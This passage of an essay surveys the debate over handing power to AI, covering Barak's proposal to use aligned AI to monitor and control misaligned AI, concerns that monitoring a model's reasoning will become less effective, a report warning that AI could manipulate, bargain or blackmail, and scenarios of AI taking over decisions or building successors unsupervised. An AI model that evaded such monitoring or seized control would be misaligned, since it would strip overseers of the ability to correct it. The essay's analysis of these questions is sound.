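Some researchers think alignment is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains their reasons, though it disagrees with them. Language models seem to pick up an understanding of human values from the text they learn from, so developers don't have to teach those values from scratch. Models have also improved gradually, which lets developers find faults in one version and correct them in the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and still learn from their mistakes.

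Even if he is right, his argument does little to support a permanent handover. Developers can learn from a failed model because they can withdraw it, but a country that had given an AI control of its army might be unable to take that control back.

Other researchers are much less confident. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer (Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). Researchers can currently check some models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

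### Keeping humans in control

Several senior people at AI companies oppose handing power to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* (thezvi, December 2026) that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has disavowed the idea. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants humans to keep control of AI.

Barak's plan is to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay more capable than misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. He accepts that on the present path this will fail and humans will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz praises the analysis but points out that the plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Like Alexander's AI army, the plan relies on aligned AI to do the guarding, but in Barak's version people would give the orders.

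Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, makes the more limited request that companies report how much of their work on AI they have automated, so that governments can see whether a handover is already happening. Reporting wouldn't prevent a handover, but governments need to know about one before they can limit it.

Mowshowitz also dislikes handoverism, but he thinks the alternatives he knows of for a world with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) are either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies also know handover is a bad solution, and that their talk of democracy hides the lack of another one. The only plan he considers less likely to fail is not building superintelligent AI. Alexander also supports a global pause, and the two disagree more about what to do if it never happens.

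Keeping humans in control also doesn't settle which humans should have that control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* is a critical account of a lecture that Ball, who now works for OpenAI, gave at Harvard in October 2026. Ball argued that people built civilisation and should go on running it. According to the article, his remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The article objects that this would create a government-protected monopoly. Alexander's warning applies here, because a small group in sole control of superintelligent AI would have the power he fears.

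### What people would give up

The writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to handing power to AI even if the handover works. She told the New York Times that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding story, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce people's power to make choices and act on them (quoted by Mowshowitz). This is a serious objection to handing over government, because government decides which choices people have. It is too broad as a description of every AI product, since someone whose software fills in her tax return may have more time for choices she cares about.

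Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, uses a thought experiment to ask whether prosperity would make up for this loss. In it, Americans can press a button that makes China the dominant power in the world, far ahead of the United States. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and they may no longer need to work. But they can never take back control. Klein thinks the future many technologists hope for is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

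Even an American with no national pride could refuse the bargain, because nothing would oblige China to keep its side once the United States had no power to insist. Alexander could say that Americans who refuse are showing the nationalism he criticises, and that would probably be true of some of them.

### "No one voted for this"

In the newsletter Obsolete, a critic of the AI industry objects that the public never agreed to let companies build machines that can replace human labour. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build them. Companies instead ask people only how they would like the machines to behave. Anthropic, for example, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with their answers.

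Democracies don't usually vote on inventions such as the car, which governments regulated after people had started driving. But a country can still ban cars from its streets, whereas it may be unable to take power back from AI. The objection also applies more to some of Alexander's proposals than to others. President Claude could take office only after elected representatives had amended the constitution and voters had chosen it. Those voters would still be choosing among systems that a few companies had already built, perhaps after AI had transformed the economy without their consent.

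The same critic accepts part of the case for delegating to AI. He writes that if robot surgeons were clearly better than human ones, it could become unethical to let humans operate. But he objects to a small group of technologists making such choices permanently for everyone else, instead of letting individuals decide what to hand over.

### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the news site Axios reported, citing anonymous sources, that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the story as describing a narrower consensus, among "some" employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei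 had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

Amodei answered the same day in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Defenders of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for it. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

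He also distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks more autonomous AI would often save lives in such tasks, though he would limit some uses, including letting AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision.

Axios stood by its reporting in a follow-up story, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). People familiar with discussions at Anthropic said the belief that AI *will* take over decisions from humans was common there. Someone can predict this without wanting it to happen.

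Axios illustrated this view with an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete quotes more of the slide and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. In the fuller quotation, the phrase appears in brackets in a question about what Anthropic's vision for a better world should be in 5, 10 or 15 years, along with a joke about infinity. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic had thought of the idea, but not whether he was serious.

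The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports Amodei's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said that in cases critical to life and safety "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction between tasks and government. His late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans is harder to reconcile with his later position, although it was a forecast. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but wonders what the democratic control Amodei calls for would mean in practice.

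The two sides may partly be talking about different things. "Some decision-making power" could mean anything from writing software to making law, and Mowshowitz says he already gives Claude some whenever it writes code for him. Axios's sources may well be right that many employees expect AI to take over important decisions, but the published evidence doesn't show how many want it to govern.

### Distrust, inevitability and money

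The AI builders named in this dispute, including Amodei, Altman, Leike and Barak, all say they oppose handing government to AI. Any explanation of why some builders favour it therefore relies on anonymous sources, outsiders such as Alexander, and what the companies do.

The best evidence for distrust of politicians as a motive is Alexander's own account. He thinks people should be disgusted by many current politicians and mourn the lives that better ones would have saved. He expects another fifty years of the same decline to end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. This clearly helps explain his support for President Claude. His motive for wanting an AI army is different, since he would want one even if the current president were admirable, in case a later one was not. Alexander is only one writer, and König found that, among the wider public, disappointment with politics had little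 to do with support for replacing politicians.

More people describe a belief that handing power to AI is inevitable. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on his Harvard lecture, Ball imagines a company whose AI does almost everything better than people do, so that human managers only slow it down. Its owners have a strong reason to let the AI run it, and if its competitors do the same, people lose control of the economy without anyone having chosen this. Ball thinks many in the industry silently expect this outcome, and he opposes it. Teslo also found a sense of helplessness among people who build AI. Some want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves.

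An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon came closest to stating this view as his own. He wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that the organisations that give more of themselves to AI have been the ones that succeed. These are impressions of a mood, not survey results. They also don't show that a handover would be good, although people who think they can't prevent one have an obvious reason to make sure the AI is aligned.

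Companies have a commercial interest in AI that works without supervision, because customers will pay more for software that finishes a job. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Competition can also make companies less cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause work on potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable one, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

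This interest explains why a company would automate programming much better than why anyone would want an AI president. In politics, it may instead give companies a reason to oppose handing AI power. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's competitors worry privately that talk of giving up control will provoke a political backlash. Opposing handover can also be good marketing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has joked that people who want a "loving ensouled machine God" to watch over them should vote for Anthropic, and those who want humanity to have the tools for its own progress should vote for OpenAI (Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*). Amodei complained that competitors repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

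In Hedges's interview about her book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore connects the wish for automated government with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century and with the science fiction that technology leaders read when they were young. Obsolete points out that Elon Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as an inspiration. In these novels, people live long, free and comfortable lives while vastly more intelligent machines, called Minds, make the major decisions. Admiring the books is weak evidence that someone wants to be governed that way, and Amodei says that he doesn't.
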